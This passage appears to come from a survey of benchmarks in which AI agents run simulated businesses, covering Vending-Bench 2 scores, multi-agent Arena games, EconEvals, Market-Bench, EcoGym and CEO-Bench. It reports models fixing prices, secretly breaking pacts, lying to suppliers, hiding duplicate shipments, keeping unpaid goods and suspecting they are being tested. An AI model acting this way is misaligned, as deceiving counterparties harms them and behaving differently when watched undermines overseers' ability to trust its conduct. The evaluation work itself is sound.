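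A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model produces 60 to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Because runs are this long, the agent has tools for taking notes and setting reminders. Only money in the bank counts at the end, so a good agent would let its stock run down in the last weeks of the year.

### One balance for several skills

To do well, an agent needs to find suppliers, bargain, spot dishonest offers, forecast demand, set prices, keep the machine stocked and handle complaints, and it has to sustain this for a year. Agents that differ greatly in these skills can end up with the same balance.

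Suppose one agent buys drinks at $1.50, keeps the machine full and sells 20 a day at $2.50. After the fee, it earns $18 a day. Another agent bargains its supplier down to $0.50, but the machine is empty so often that it sells only 10 drinks a day, so it also earns $18 a day. Both agents finish the year with $7,070, and a firm choosing between them couldn't tell from their scores that the first is better at stock control and the second at purchasing.

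The records of each run contain much more information, such as the prices the agent paid. Andon Labs reports that the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers.

A bargaining test doesn't quite measure either of these. TERMS-Bench negotiations are too short to show whether an agent would still be checking its stock late in a simulated year, and they give the agent only one counterpart, so it can't look for a cheaper one. When Gemini 3 Pro led Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs noted that the model preferred to find a supplier with good prices from the start instead of negotiating. Such an agent could get low prices even with a mediocre bargaining score.

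Three of the top ten models on Vending-Bench 2 in September 2026 also had TERMS-Bench results. GPT-5.5 did worst of the three on both. Claude Opus 4.6 won more of the surplus than Claude Opus 4.7 in TERMS-Bench but finished about $2,900 behind it in Vending-Bench 2. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a model that negotiates better doesn't always run the simulated shop better.

### The first version

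*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the first version of the test, from February 2025. The agent ran a simpler business in which it had to order stock, set prices and pay daily fees. Each job was easy, but a run took more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, two of the better models at the time, made a profit in most of their runs.

Results varied widely between runs, and every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In some, the agent misread the delivery schedule or forgot its orders. In others, it fell into what Petersson calls "meltdown" loops about side issues and rarely recovered from them. The web and office agents in Duan and colleagues' records recovered from about half of their errors, so predicting the same rate here would have been much too optimistic.

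Petersson found no clear correlation between when an agent broke down and when its context window filled up. The context window is the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, so this suggests that lack of memory was not the cause. Some other memory problem may still have contributed, because an agent can misread a delivery date that is in its context window.

For the second version, Andon Labs added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. It also gave agents better planning tools and simplified the score to the bank balance after a year. Dollar figures from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

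### The leaderboard in late 2026

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led a leaderboard of 63 models with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The gap is larger than their listed error margins added together, so it is probably not luck. Later that month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported results for three newer models, and GPT-6 Sol took second place.

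By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken Astra with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The lead of about $970 is smaller than Astra's error margin of $1,074, so it could easily be luck.

The table shows selected scores. The scores for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from 新智元, and the rest come from Andon Labs. Fable 5.2 was 12th on the full leaderboard.

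| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | $9,047 |
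| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | $7,524 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

A general capability index would have been a poor guide to some of these results. In September, Epoch AI's index rated GPT-6 Astra only two points above Claude Fable 5.1, but Astra earned almost three times as much in Vending-Bench 2. This is one striking pair, and the index might predict results much better across all 63 models.

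Newer models from the same developer don't always do better either. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. In a talk also called *Vending-Bench* (2026), Petersson said that Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had done worse than Opus 4.7, which surprised the team so much that it first suspected a fault in the test. Petersson found a possible explanation for Opus 4.8's result in Anthropic's documentation. According to the documentation, the company had removed the part of the training that was meant to teach business skills.

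If this explanation is right, a high balance depends partly on business training, and general ability doesn't fully make up for a lack of it. Petersson says one purpose of the test is now to find out whether models trained heavily on long coding tasks can also do other long tasks, such as running a business. The drop from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 suggests coding training doesn't carry over completely. But the two models probably differ in other ways too, and only a comparison of models that differ solely in business training could show whether the explanation is right.

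Andon Labs also tracks the record score over time. A straight line fits the records closely (R² of 0.95) and rises by $822 a month. Because records can only go up, the close fit is less impressive than it sounds. The line is also little help in predicting the score of a particular developer's next model, which may well be lower than that of its previous one.

The ranking also depends on the type of average. The leaderboard offers both the ordinary average and the geometric mean, which for five runs is the fifth root of the five balances multiplied together. Suppose one agent finishes four runs with $10,000 and one with $1,000, while another finishes all five with $7,000. The first agent has the higher ordinary average, at $8,200, but its geometric mean is about $6,310, lower than the second agent's $7,000. An owner with a single shop might prefer the second agent, because one terrible year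 could close the shop.

The balance doesn't include the fees for running the model. A simulated year costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees cuts Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from $1,087 to $381. Five runs of Astra cost about $4,000, which helps explain why there are so few runs per model.

### Where the $63,000 estimate comes from

A dollar score has no obvious maximum, so it is hard to tell how good $16,484 is. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in a year. The estimate rests on three assumptions:

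- The player stocks the most profitable product that any model found in the first runs of Vending-Bench 2, which was family-size bags of Doritos.
- The player gets suppliers to sell at half price.
- The player studies the first 60 days of sales and then works out the best way to stock the machine.

Andon Labs calculated that such a player would make $206 a day for 302 days. This comes to $62,212, or $62,712 including the starting $500. By this standard, Gemini 4 Carbon reached about 26 percent of what is possible with good play.

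Andon Labs considers the estimate conservative. Its real vending machines have sold tungsten cubes for $500 each, and people have often talked those machines into giving things away. But the estimate also relies on hindsight, because Andon Labs chose the best product after seeing what many runs had found, while a player would have to discover it. If a good player could make only half as much per day, the total would be about $31,600, and Gemini 4 Carbon would already have passed half of that.

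Epoch AI describes $63,000 as what "a strong human strategy" could reach, and concludes that the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. The figure is a calculation of how much room there may be for improvement. No person has reached it in a measured run, so it can't establish how well a skilled person would do.

The first version had a human baseline of $844, according to IntuitionLabs, a consulting firm. The best models in that version averaged thousands of dollars. The rules have since changed, so that result doesn't show how people would do in Vending-Bench 2, but it is a reason to doubt that an ordinary person would make close to $63,000.

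### Several agents at one location

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can undercut each other, trade, send money and exchange e-mails, but each has its own score. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the agents in a July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which.

Every model with both a solo and a competitive score had a lower balance when competing. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in the July round. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished last with about $3,200. In the September round, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 played four games against each other.

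| Model | Round | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

GPT-6 Sol was far ahead in the solo test and also won three of the four September Arena games. The solo test was less useful for predicting closer contests. Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol in the solo test but finished behind it in the Arena, and the same happened to Grok 4.7 against Opus 5.5. Both Arena gaps were small, about $400 and $164, so luck could explain them. But the only major change from the solo test was the presence of rivals, and the solo scores had already failed to identify the winner in July.

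Arena balances from different rounds are not comparable, because each depends on which other models were playing. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in July with about $7,400, while Grok 4.7 came last in September with $7,930, but the two never played each other in these rounds.

Some press reports confuse the solo test with the Arena competition. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) says that Opus 5 finished the competition with the highest average balance, $11,182. Miranda (2026), in *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir*, also presents this figure as a competition result, but it is Opus 5's score from the solo leaderboard. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 came second in the Arena with about $7,000.

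The mistake matters because Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals in these games, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 finished slightly behind a model that had broken far fewer, but a reader who thinks it won by a wide margin might conclude that breaking agreements helps a model win.

### Price agreements and broken promises

Several agents tried to fix prices without being told to. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, describes one attempt. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

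Suppose each machine would sell 20 bottles a day at the agreed price of $2.15, for a profit of $13. If one agent charges a cent less and doubles its sales to 40 bottles, its profit rises to $25.60. The agents that keep to the agreement lose customers, so they have a reason to cut their prices too.

Opus 5 proposed or joined a price agreement in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs. Miranda reports that the model turned down collusion in early rounds on ethical grounds but later gave in. It once suggested dividing up the products instead of fixing prices, and reasoned that this would not be an anticompetitive agreement. It promised Kimi K3 that a pact would last all year, secretly broke it 12 days later, and waited another week before admitting it. In another game, it sent an e-mail calling for an end to the price war while planning to keep cutting prices on its most profitable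 products.

Other models have tried to control their rivals in different ways. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Fable 5 was the only model to start a price agreement in games against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 5 also tried to become a wholesaler, offering discounts to buyers who kept to its retail prices. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the offer and repeatedly reported it to the management.

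Models from the same developer can differ in whether they collude. Claude Opus 5.5, released after Opus 5, considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time. Its balance also fell by the smallest percentage from its solo result when it had to compete. This suggests that an agent can do reasonably well without colluding, but the evidence is weak because neither of its opponents colluded either.

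The Arena tests whether agents can make deals with each other and whether they keep them, which TERMS-Bench leaves out. But the final balances do not isolate these skills. An agent may earn less because it kept a promise, trusted a rival that broke one, or ran out of stock.

### Suppliers that believe false claims

A more basic doubt is that language models play the suppliers and may accept claims that a real wholesaler would check. For example, an agent could promise large future orders in return for a discount and then never place them. If the simulated suppliers believe such promises too easily, a good score may partly reflect skill at fooling language models.

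Andon Labs' records include some false claims that worked. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda to a supplier that had refused to lower the price to $1.00. On day 6, Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. If the agent sold 20 sodas a day, this lie would save it about $2,500 over the rest of the year, more than the $1,302 by which it trailed Grok 4.7.

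Miranda describes another case in which Opus 5 told a supplier that an order had contained the wrong products. It said that it had physically opened the box to check, which it could not have done. It got 72 free items, though a real wholesaler might have asked for a photograph first.

Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By this standard, all three models in the September report lied to suppliers. In one e-mail, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks.

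Grok 4.7 told one supplier that another was charging $2.45 for soft drinks, although the real price was $2.55. It also wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to remove from sale. All these actions can raise an agent's balance, which is the only thing that counts under the instructions.

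Andon Labs has conceded part of the objection about suppliers. When discussing how high scores could go, it noted that a perfect player would bargain prices down to zero, since the suppliers are language models that it could trick into giving goods away. No model seems to have come close to this.

Some evidence supports the test. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest balance of any model in September, so a model doesn't need to fool suppliers to score well. Real suppliers also sometimes believe false quotes, so a discount won by lying doesn't prove that the simulation is unrealistic. Andon Labs based the dishonest suppliers, delays and refund demands on its experience with real vending machines, so the agents face some realistic problems.

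It is still unclear how much each model gained from false claims or from suppliers that were easy to persuade. Researchers could find out by replaying the same negotiations without the false claims, or by having different language models play the suppliers. GPT-5.4's bargaining results varied greatly from one seller to another, so the choice of supplier model could change the Vending-Bench rankings considerably. The choice would probably matter more for agents that bargain a lot than for those that mainly look for suppliers with low prices.

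### Agents that recognise the test

Agents may also behave differently because they know they are in a test. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the original paper that each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how much sales fall when the price rises. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and suspected that customer complaints were part of the test.

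Vending-Bench 2 uses the same sales model as the first version, so an agent that remembered the formula could use it to choose its prices and raise its score. But 新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 ordered in small quantities, missed out on wholesale prices and paid about 40 percent more for the same goods. For the agent that buys 20 drinks a day at $1.50 each and makes an $18 profit, paying 40 percent more would cut the daily profit to $6.

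Andon Labs says the model did poorly partly because it was reluctant to take risks, but also because it bargained weakly and had trouble remembering things. Its score is therefore hard to interpret. The model might take more risks in a real shop, where nobody was testing it, or it might be just as cautious.

The same uncertainty affects the findings about honesty. In his talk, Petersson gave the example of a Fable model that considered refusing a refund for a faulty product because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed. A model that reasons like this might treat real customers better. Petersson proposes starting simulations from a real business's saved history, so that the agent has less reason to suspect a test. In early trials, this substantially reduced signs of suspicion, especially in the first few turns.

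### A closed test

Vending-Bench 2 is also closed, so outsiders can't run it more times or change the suppliers or harness. This makes it hard to check whether small differences between models would hold up, or whether a model does badly because of some detail in the simulator. Epoch AI takes its results from Andon Labs' leaderboard instead of running the test itself.

Developers can't easily train a model on the exact suppliers and customers in a closed test. But this protection is only partial, because the published paper and website describe the rules in detail, and Fable 5.2 had evidently learned some of them. *EcoGym* includes an open version of the vending task that other researchers can inspect and change.

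## EconEvals, Market-Bench and EcoGym: whether success carries over between business tasks

Three suites give some evidence on whether a model that runs one simulated shop well would also do well at other business tasks, such as scheduling staff or running a website. Models' rankings on different tasks agree fairly well when the models differ greatly in quality, but hardly at all in EcoGym, the only one of the three that gives models of about the same age several different businesses to run.

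### Buying, scheduling and pricing in EconEvals

EconEvals consists of three tests in which the agent has to discover some of the facts by trial and error over 100 periods. Each period is a new chat session, so the agent depends on its own notes and a tool that lists its past results.

In the procurement test, the agent has a budget and a price list for bundles of equipment, and it tries to equip as many workers as possible. It doesn't know how effective each product is. The products fall into k categories. If E₁ to Eₖ are the total effectiveness it buys in each category, then

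workers equipped = (E₁ × E₂ × … × Eₖ)^(1/k)

With two categories, buying 5 in each equips five workers, buying 8 and 2 equips four, and buying 10 and 0 equips none, so the agent needs to buy something from each category. Its score is the number of workers its best plan equips, as a percentage of the most the budget allows.

In the scheduling test, the agent assigns workers to tasks without knowing which workers suit which tasks. A worker and a task count as a problem if each is a better match for the other than its current match. After each attempt, the agent sees a few of these problems. The final assignment scores 100 if it has no problems and 0 if it has as many as a random assignment.

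In the pricing test, the agent sets prices while customers' price sensitivity drifts steadily or rises and falls in a cycle. The agent's score is its profit over the last 50 periods as a percentage of the highest possible profit.

Fish and colleagues made 12 versions of each test at each of three levels. The basic level has 12 products to choose from, 10 workers to assign and one price to set. The hard level has 100 products, 50 workers and 10 prices. The February 2026 edition of the study reports these scores at the hard level:

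| Model | Procurement | Scheduling | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5 | 75.6 | 90.5 | 58.9 |
| o4-mini | 60.9 | 19.8 | 49.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.6 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0 | 45.7 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.5 | 16.1 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 10.9 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 3.2 | 46.7 |

The study doesn't report correlations between the tests, but they can be calculated from these scores. The rank correlation is 0.88 between procurement and scheduling, 0.50 between scheduling and pricing, and 0.43 between procurement and pricing. Pricing correlates less with the other two mainly because GPT-4.1 came second in pricing but seventh in both of the others.

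General progress in models could explain much of the 0.88 correlation, so the correlation is not strong evidence that success carries over between tasks. The eight models came out over 18 months, and Fish and colleagues estimate that hard-level scores rose in that period by 41 points a year in procurement, 50 in scheduling and 18 in pricing.

The three tests seem to need different skills. In procurement, models that reason at length before answering were better at fitting purchases into the budget, which is mostly calculation. In scheduling, the models that scored well rarely repeated a pairing that had already caused a problem. In pricing, Gemini 3 Pro led because it anticipated how the market would change. At the basic level, it did this in 10 of the 12 versions, while GPT-5 mostly searched for a better price close to its current one.

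Within a single test, models ranked in roughly the same order at each difficulty level. Fish and colleagues found no pair of models that switched order between levels by more than chance could explain. But scores at the basic level did not show how far apart the models would be at harder levels. In scheduling, four models scored 100 at the basic level, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which scored 36.3 and 90.5 at the hard level.

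### Preferences as well as abilities

Two equally able agents may also run a business differently because they prioritize different goals. EconEvals includes "litmus tests", which give a model two conflicting goals and measure how it trades them off.

In one of these tests, the agent assigns tasks to four workers of differing productivity. It is told to maximise the company's revenue and minimise differences in pay, but not which matters more. Equalising pay reduces revenue by about 30 percent. On a scale from 0 for full equality to 1 for full efficiency, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.69 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.00. None of the other 14 models scored above 0.33.

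Both models came close to the best possible result when the instructions named only one goal, so ability doesn't explain this difference. A firm that gave them the vague instructions would still earn much more with Gemini 3 Pro, and it couldn't have predicted this from tests with a single clear goal.

Another litmus test offers the model a choice between $100 now and a larger sum later. The 16 models' choices implied annual interest rates from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An agent with the higher rate would turn down many investments that one with the lower rate would accept.

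There is a little evidence that such preferences carry over to other settings. Companies whose models leaned towards equal pay also tended to have models that Americans rated as further to the political left. But this comparison covers only four companies, and political opinions are very different from business decisions.

### Buying and selling in Market-Bench

Market-Bench splits a single trade into two stages, so it gives some idea of whether an agent that buys well also sells well. Zheng and colleagues gave 22,500 units of money to each of 20 models and had them compete for six rounds.

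In each round, the models first bid for limited stocks of eight products. The highest bidders win and pay what they bid, so a higher bid is more likely to win but leaves less profit. Each model then sets its retail prices and writes a slogan. Simulated buyers have hidden tastes, such as a preference for ethical or exclusive goods, and are more likely to consider a seller whose slogan matches them. Each buyer then buys from the cheapest seller it is considering.

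Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the largest average profit, 36,589. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 26,104, o3 made 13,368 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 10,619. Most of the others made less than 4,000. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with only 14 billion parameters, made almost as much as GPT-4o. Qwen3 30B-A3B made nothing because it never submitted a valid bid, so its result reflects its ability to follow a format more than its business sense.

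Acquiring stock mattered most for profit. The rank correlation between profit and bidding efficiency, which combines how much of the requested stock a model won with how little it overpaid, was 0.68. But a model that bought well could still sell badly. o3 met 42 percent of the demand that reached it, about twice as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet made little more than a third of Gemini's profit because its margin was lower.

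In the published scores for all 20 models, bidding efficiency and profit margin have a rank correlation of about 0.61. This suggests that skill at buying and skill at selling go together to some extent. But part of the correlation is automatic, because paying less for stock raises the margin at any retail price. The models also range from small open ones to some of the best of 2025, and such a wide range makes a positive correlation likely, as in EconEvals.

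Slogans hardly seemed to matter, as the rank correlation between profit and how well a model's slogans matched buyers' tastes was only 0.16. But the simulation gave marketing skill little chance to affect profit, so this result doesn't show that it is unimportant in business. All the models' average match scores were between 0.64 and 0.69, and under the simulator's formula, a gap that small changes a seller's chances by about 5 percent at most, even with the buyers who care most about slogans. Each buyer also considered 12 of the 20 sellers, so a poor slogan rarely kept a buyer from seeing a good price.

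Early luck may also have a lasting effect, since a model that wins stock in the first round has more money for the next auction. Zheng and colleagues tested only one market with one set of rules, so buying may have mattered partly because of how scarce they made the stock.

### The three businesses in EcoGym

*EcoGym* is a more direct test, because the same models run three quite different businesses, each for up to 365 simulated days. The agent can take only a few actions a day and has to work out many of the rules itself.

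**Vending.** The agent runs a shop that can stock more than 600 products in 37 categories. The task is a simpler version of Vending-Bench. Wholesale prices are fixed, so the agent doesn't have to bargain with suppliers or avoid dishonest ones. It can take four actions a day, such as researching products, placing an order or changing a price. Its score is its net worth, including unsold stock and orders that haven't arrived yet.

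The main hidden rule is how demand responds to price:

demand = base demand × (retail price / reference price)^η

The reference price is normally the wholesale price. The exponent η is about −2 for everyday goods and −3 for snacks and alcohol, and base demand rises and falls with a hidden season. If an everyday product costs $1, the most profitable price is $2, where demand is a quarter of the base and each sale earns $1. For a snack that costs $1, the best price is $1.50. An agent that doubled the wholesale price of everything would earn about 16 percent less on snacks than it could, and would have to try other prices to find out.

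**Freelance.** The agent looks for paid jobs, does them and tries not to burn out. It can take five actions a day. The jobs are adapted from existing tests of programming, finance, science and law, and another language model checks the work and sets the pay. Working uses energy, failure adds stress, and rest costs money. The run ends early if the agent has no money or energy left or becomes too stressed.

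The score is income, but the agent's instructions are to achieve the best combination of wealth and skills. An agent that follows them could therefore rank lower than one that pursues only income.

**Operation.** The agent manages an online platform that would gradually lose all its users if left alone. It can take one action a day: advertise for new users, make the site more engaging, pay creators or tighten moderation. Each action has side effects that the agent has to discover. For instance, making the site more engaging keeps users but lowers content quality, while stricter moderation raises quality but discourages creators. The score is the average number of daily users.

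The table shows the results for all 11 models, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Vending: net worth | Freelance: income | Operation: daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11,275 (1) | 2,581 (2) | 1,281 (4) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5,675 (2) | 1,577 (3) | 1,258 (5) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2,776 (3) | 0 (tied 9) | 1,090 (10) |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 1,872 (4) | 583 (7) | 1,181 (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,817 (5) | 61 (8) | 1,572 (1) |
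| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1,746 (6) | 0 (tied 9) | 1,373 (2) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,062 (7) | 1,434 (4) | 1,033 (11) |
| Kimi K2 | 942 (8) | 0 (tied 9) | 1,109 (9) |
| GLM-4.7 | 939 (9) | 842 (5) | 1,302 (3) |
| Qwen3 235B | 674 (10) | 839 (6) | 1,115 (8) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 475 (11) | 2,991 (1) | 1,220 (6) |

A different model did best in each task. GPT-5 Mini earned the most in Freelance, more than the larger and newer GPT-5.2, but came last in Vending. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attracted the most users in Operation but earned almost nothing in Freelance.

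The study's comparison of the top two models in each business suggests why the winners differed. In Vending, Gemini 3 Pro used its daily actions to explore the market, while Gemini 3 Flash often waited. In Freelance, GPT-5 Mini made almost no invalid moves, while Gemini 3 Pro wasted actions by repeating the same queries. In Operation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that quantity mattered more than quality. Its platform ended up with 643 pieces of content, while the runner-up's had 326 of higher quality.

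### How far the three rankings agree

*EcoGym* doesn't report correlations between the three businesses. The rank correlations calculated from the table are about −0.06 between Vending and Freelance, 0.14 between Vending and Operation, and 0.06 between Freelance and Operation. On these figures, a model's rank in one business would not have helped a buyer predict its rank in another.

But this is weak evidence that the skills are unrelated. With only 11 models, a correlation near zero is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.6. One model can also change the result a lot. For example, the correlation between Vending and Freelance is 0.26 without GPT-5 Mini. Three models also tied at zero in Freelance, so their order there is unknown.

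Luck also makes the rankings less reliable. The Vending scores are averages of five runs, but single runs of both Gemini models had a standard deviation of about 4,100, so their averages are uncertain by roughly 1,850. Six of the other models finished between 939 and 1,872. Even if their results varied only a quarter as much, luck could easily have changed their order. Repeated runs of a few models varied less in Freelance and Operation, but each published score for those tasks comes from a single run.

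The models were also all from the second half of 2025, and most were among their developers' best at the time. Correlations shrink in such a narrow group, so EcoGym's lower correlations don't show that its businesses have less in common than EconEvals' procurement and scheduling tasks do. But a buyer choosing between current models faces a group more like EcoGym's, and can't count on the higher correlations from EconEvals.

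Gemini 3 Pro's results are some evidence that success carries over. It was the only model in the top four in all three businesses, and it led procurement and pricing in EconEvals. It also led Vending-Bench 2 around that time, as we would expect if skill carries over between similar vending tasks. A firm that wanted one model for several kinds of work could reasonably have chosen it, even though it came first in only one of the three businesses.

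### How settings change the results

Several other experiments in *EcoGym* show that an agent's result depends heavily on its harness and settings. The largest effect came from memory. By default, an agent could see only its last 128 steps. The researchers tried adding four kinds of memory in Vending:

| Added memory | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,675 | 11,274 |
| Working: the raw text of recent steps | 10,099 | 13,679 |
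| Symbolic: a table of facts such as the cash balance | 9,661 | 15,567 |
| Episodic: a searchable store of past events | 8,127 | 18,939 |
| Mem0, a commercial product | 7,360 | 15,406 |

Every kind of memory raised both models' net worth. Flash with working memory came close to Pro without memory, so a better harness made up for most of the difference between the two models. Episodic memory raised Pro's net worth by 68 percent.

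But the best choice depended on both the model and the business. Flash did best with working memory in all three businesses, while Pro did best with a different kind of memory in each, and working memory made it worse in Freelance. This makes results harder to carry over between businesses, because a harness that helps a model run a shop may hurt its performance elsewhere.

Letting the models see more past steps did not reliably improve their results. In Operation, Pro did best when it could see 128 steps and got steadily worse as that number rose to 1,024. Flash improved at first, then declined, then recovered at 1,024 steps to about Pro's best result. The irregular pattern could be partly due to chance.

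Both models did better when they could reason before each action. In Operation, Flash's daily users rose from 1,197 to 1,398 and Pro's from 1,296 to 1,511. If the main table used these scores, Pro would move up to second place and Flash to third, and the correlation between Vending and Operation would rise from 0.14 to about 0.35. Changing how just two models are run can therefore shift these correlations, though other models might have gained just as much from reasoning.

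The researchers also varied the number of product categories in Vending. When the number rose from eight to 37, Flash's average net worth rose from 3,530 to 5,675, while Pro's fell from 14,316 to 11,275. The researchers conclude that Pro failed to take advantage of the wider choice. The evidence for this is thin, because the standard deviations between Pro's runs ranged from 4,100 to 6,500.

### The human baseline

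Human experts took part only in Operation, where a run took them about 45 minutes and they averaged 1,404 daily users. Vending and Freelance need 1,500 to 2,000 steps, and the researchers found it hard to keep people's attention for that long.

*EcoGym* reports that four models beat the human average of 1,404 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and the two Gemini models), but only Claude did so in the main results. Gemini 3 Pro also passed it when it reasoned before each action, and Flash just missed it. DeepSeek's published score is only 1,090. The claim of superhuman performance therefore holds for one model, or two with the right settings, on a task with only four possible actions. It doesn't show how people would compare in the other two businesses, and the lack of correlation between businesses is a reason not to extrapolate.

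### Newer models in other simulated businesses

Nobody seems to have published results for newer models in these three businesses. In April 2026, the *EcoGym* project page still described only the original 11 models. Later simulations by other researchers measure several business abilities separately, and they too find that the most profitable model is not the best at everything.

In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 models run online stores for a simulated year, starting with ¥100,000. The suppliers bargain by fixed rules adapted from TERMS-Bench, and about a quarter of them turn dishonest. The researchers scored the models on final assets, and also on bargaining, fraud avoidance, solvency, efficiency, execution and learning.

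GPT-5.6 Sol finished with the highest average, ¥1,431,425, but came 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, yet its profit was only about average. This suggests that a bargaining score may not predict business success, even when the bargaining is part of running the business.

One possible reason is that Opus 4.7 did less, and good prices don't help a shop much if it buys few goods. Opus 4.7 finished the year in 432 turns, while Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628. Turns are only a rough measure of activity, though, because an agent can do several things in one turn.

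The two models' ranking also changes between simulated shops. Opus 4.7 finished about $1,300 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in Vending-Bench 2 but far behind it here. The Vending-Bench 2 gap is small enough that luck might explain it, but someone who chose a model based on that result would not have expected Opus 4.7 to do so much worse here.

Most models also failed to learn from experience. Fan and colleagues looked at 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, and 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting better prices as the year went on. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which comes from the Alibaba team that built the benchmark, improved the most.

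In *AutoVend* (2026), another vending machine simulation, GPT-6.1 Sol finished with average net assets of ¥309,350, about twice as much as GLM-5.3-Flash in second place. But it lost about ¥30 per machine per day to poor pricing, compared with ¥2.45 for GLM, and wasted a larger share of its stock. It partly made up for this with a better selection of products and fuller shelves. It used its tools 3,950 times, nearly six times as often as GLM, so the amount of work done may again have mattered more than skill at any one part of the job.

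High sales don't guarantee high profits either. In *RetailBench* (2026), which simulates a supermarket, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sold the most, but GPT-5.5 ended with the highest net worth of any model. Its net worth of 24,351 was less than a fifth of the 131,510 that a reference policy with access to hidden information achieved.

Success does sometimes carry over. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates a supply chain of six firms that negotiate and trade. Each of eight models ran one coffee roaster for 90 days, while a fixed model ran the other five firms. The job is somewhat different from running a vending machine, because the roaster sells to other firms instead of to passers-by. GPT-6 Astra, which led Vending-Bench 2 in September, came a close second to Claude Sonnet 5.5.

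## CEO-Bench: a simulated company that needs several capabilities at once

In CEO-Bench, an agent runs a company that sells software by subscription. It has to win and keep customers, improve the product, negotiate with large buyers and respond to competitors, and it does much of this by writing and running its own programs. Chen and colleagues left out security, along with legal compliance and fundraising, to keep the cost of each run down.

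### How the simulated company works

The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent manages it for 500 simulated days. The score is the cash in the bank at the end. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

The agent has 34 tools for jobs such as setting prices, buying advertising and starting research projects, and it can use them any number of times in each simulated week. It can also search a database of 19 tables, which record payments, subscriptions, support requests and the results of advertising. The agent can call the tools from code, so it can write one program that finds every customer who pays more than the average for a plan and gives each of them a discount.

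Customers belong to 26 groups, some of which stay hidden until the agent pays for market research. Each customer has a maximum price and expects higher quality at higher prices. At renewal, a customer chooses the plan that most exceeds these expectations, or cancels if no plan meets them. The agent can't see the expectations, so it has to infer them from cancellations, complaints on a simulated social network and other indirect signs.

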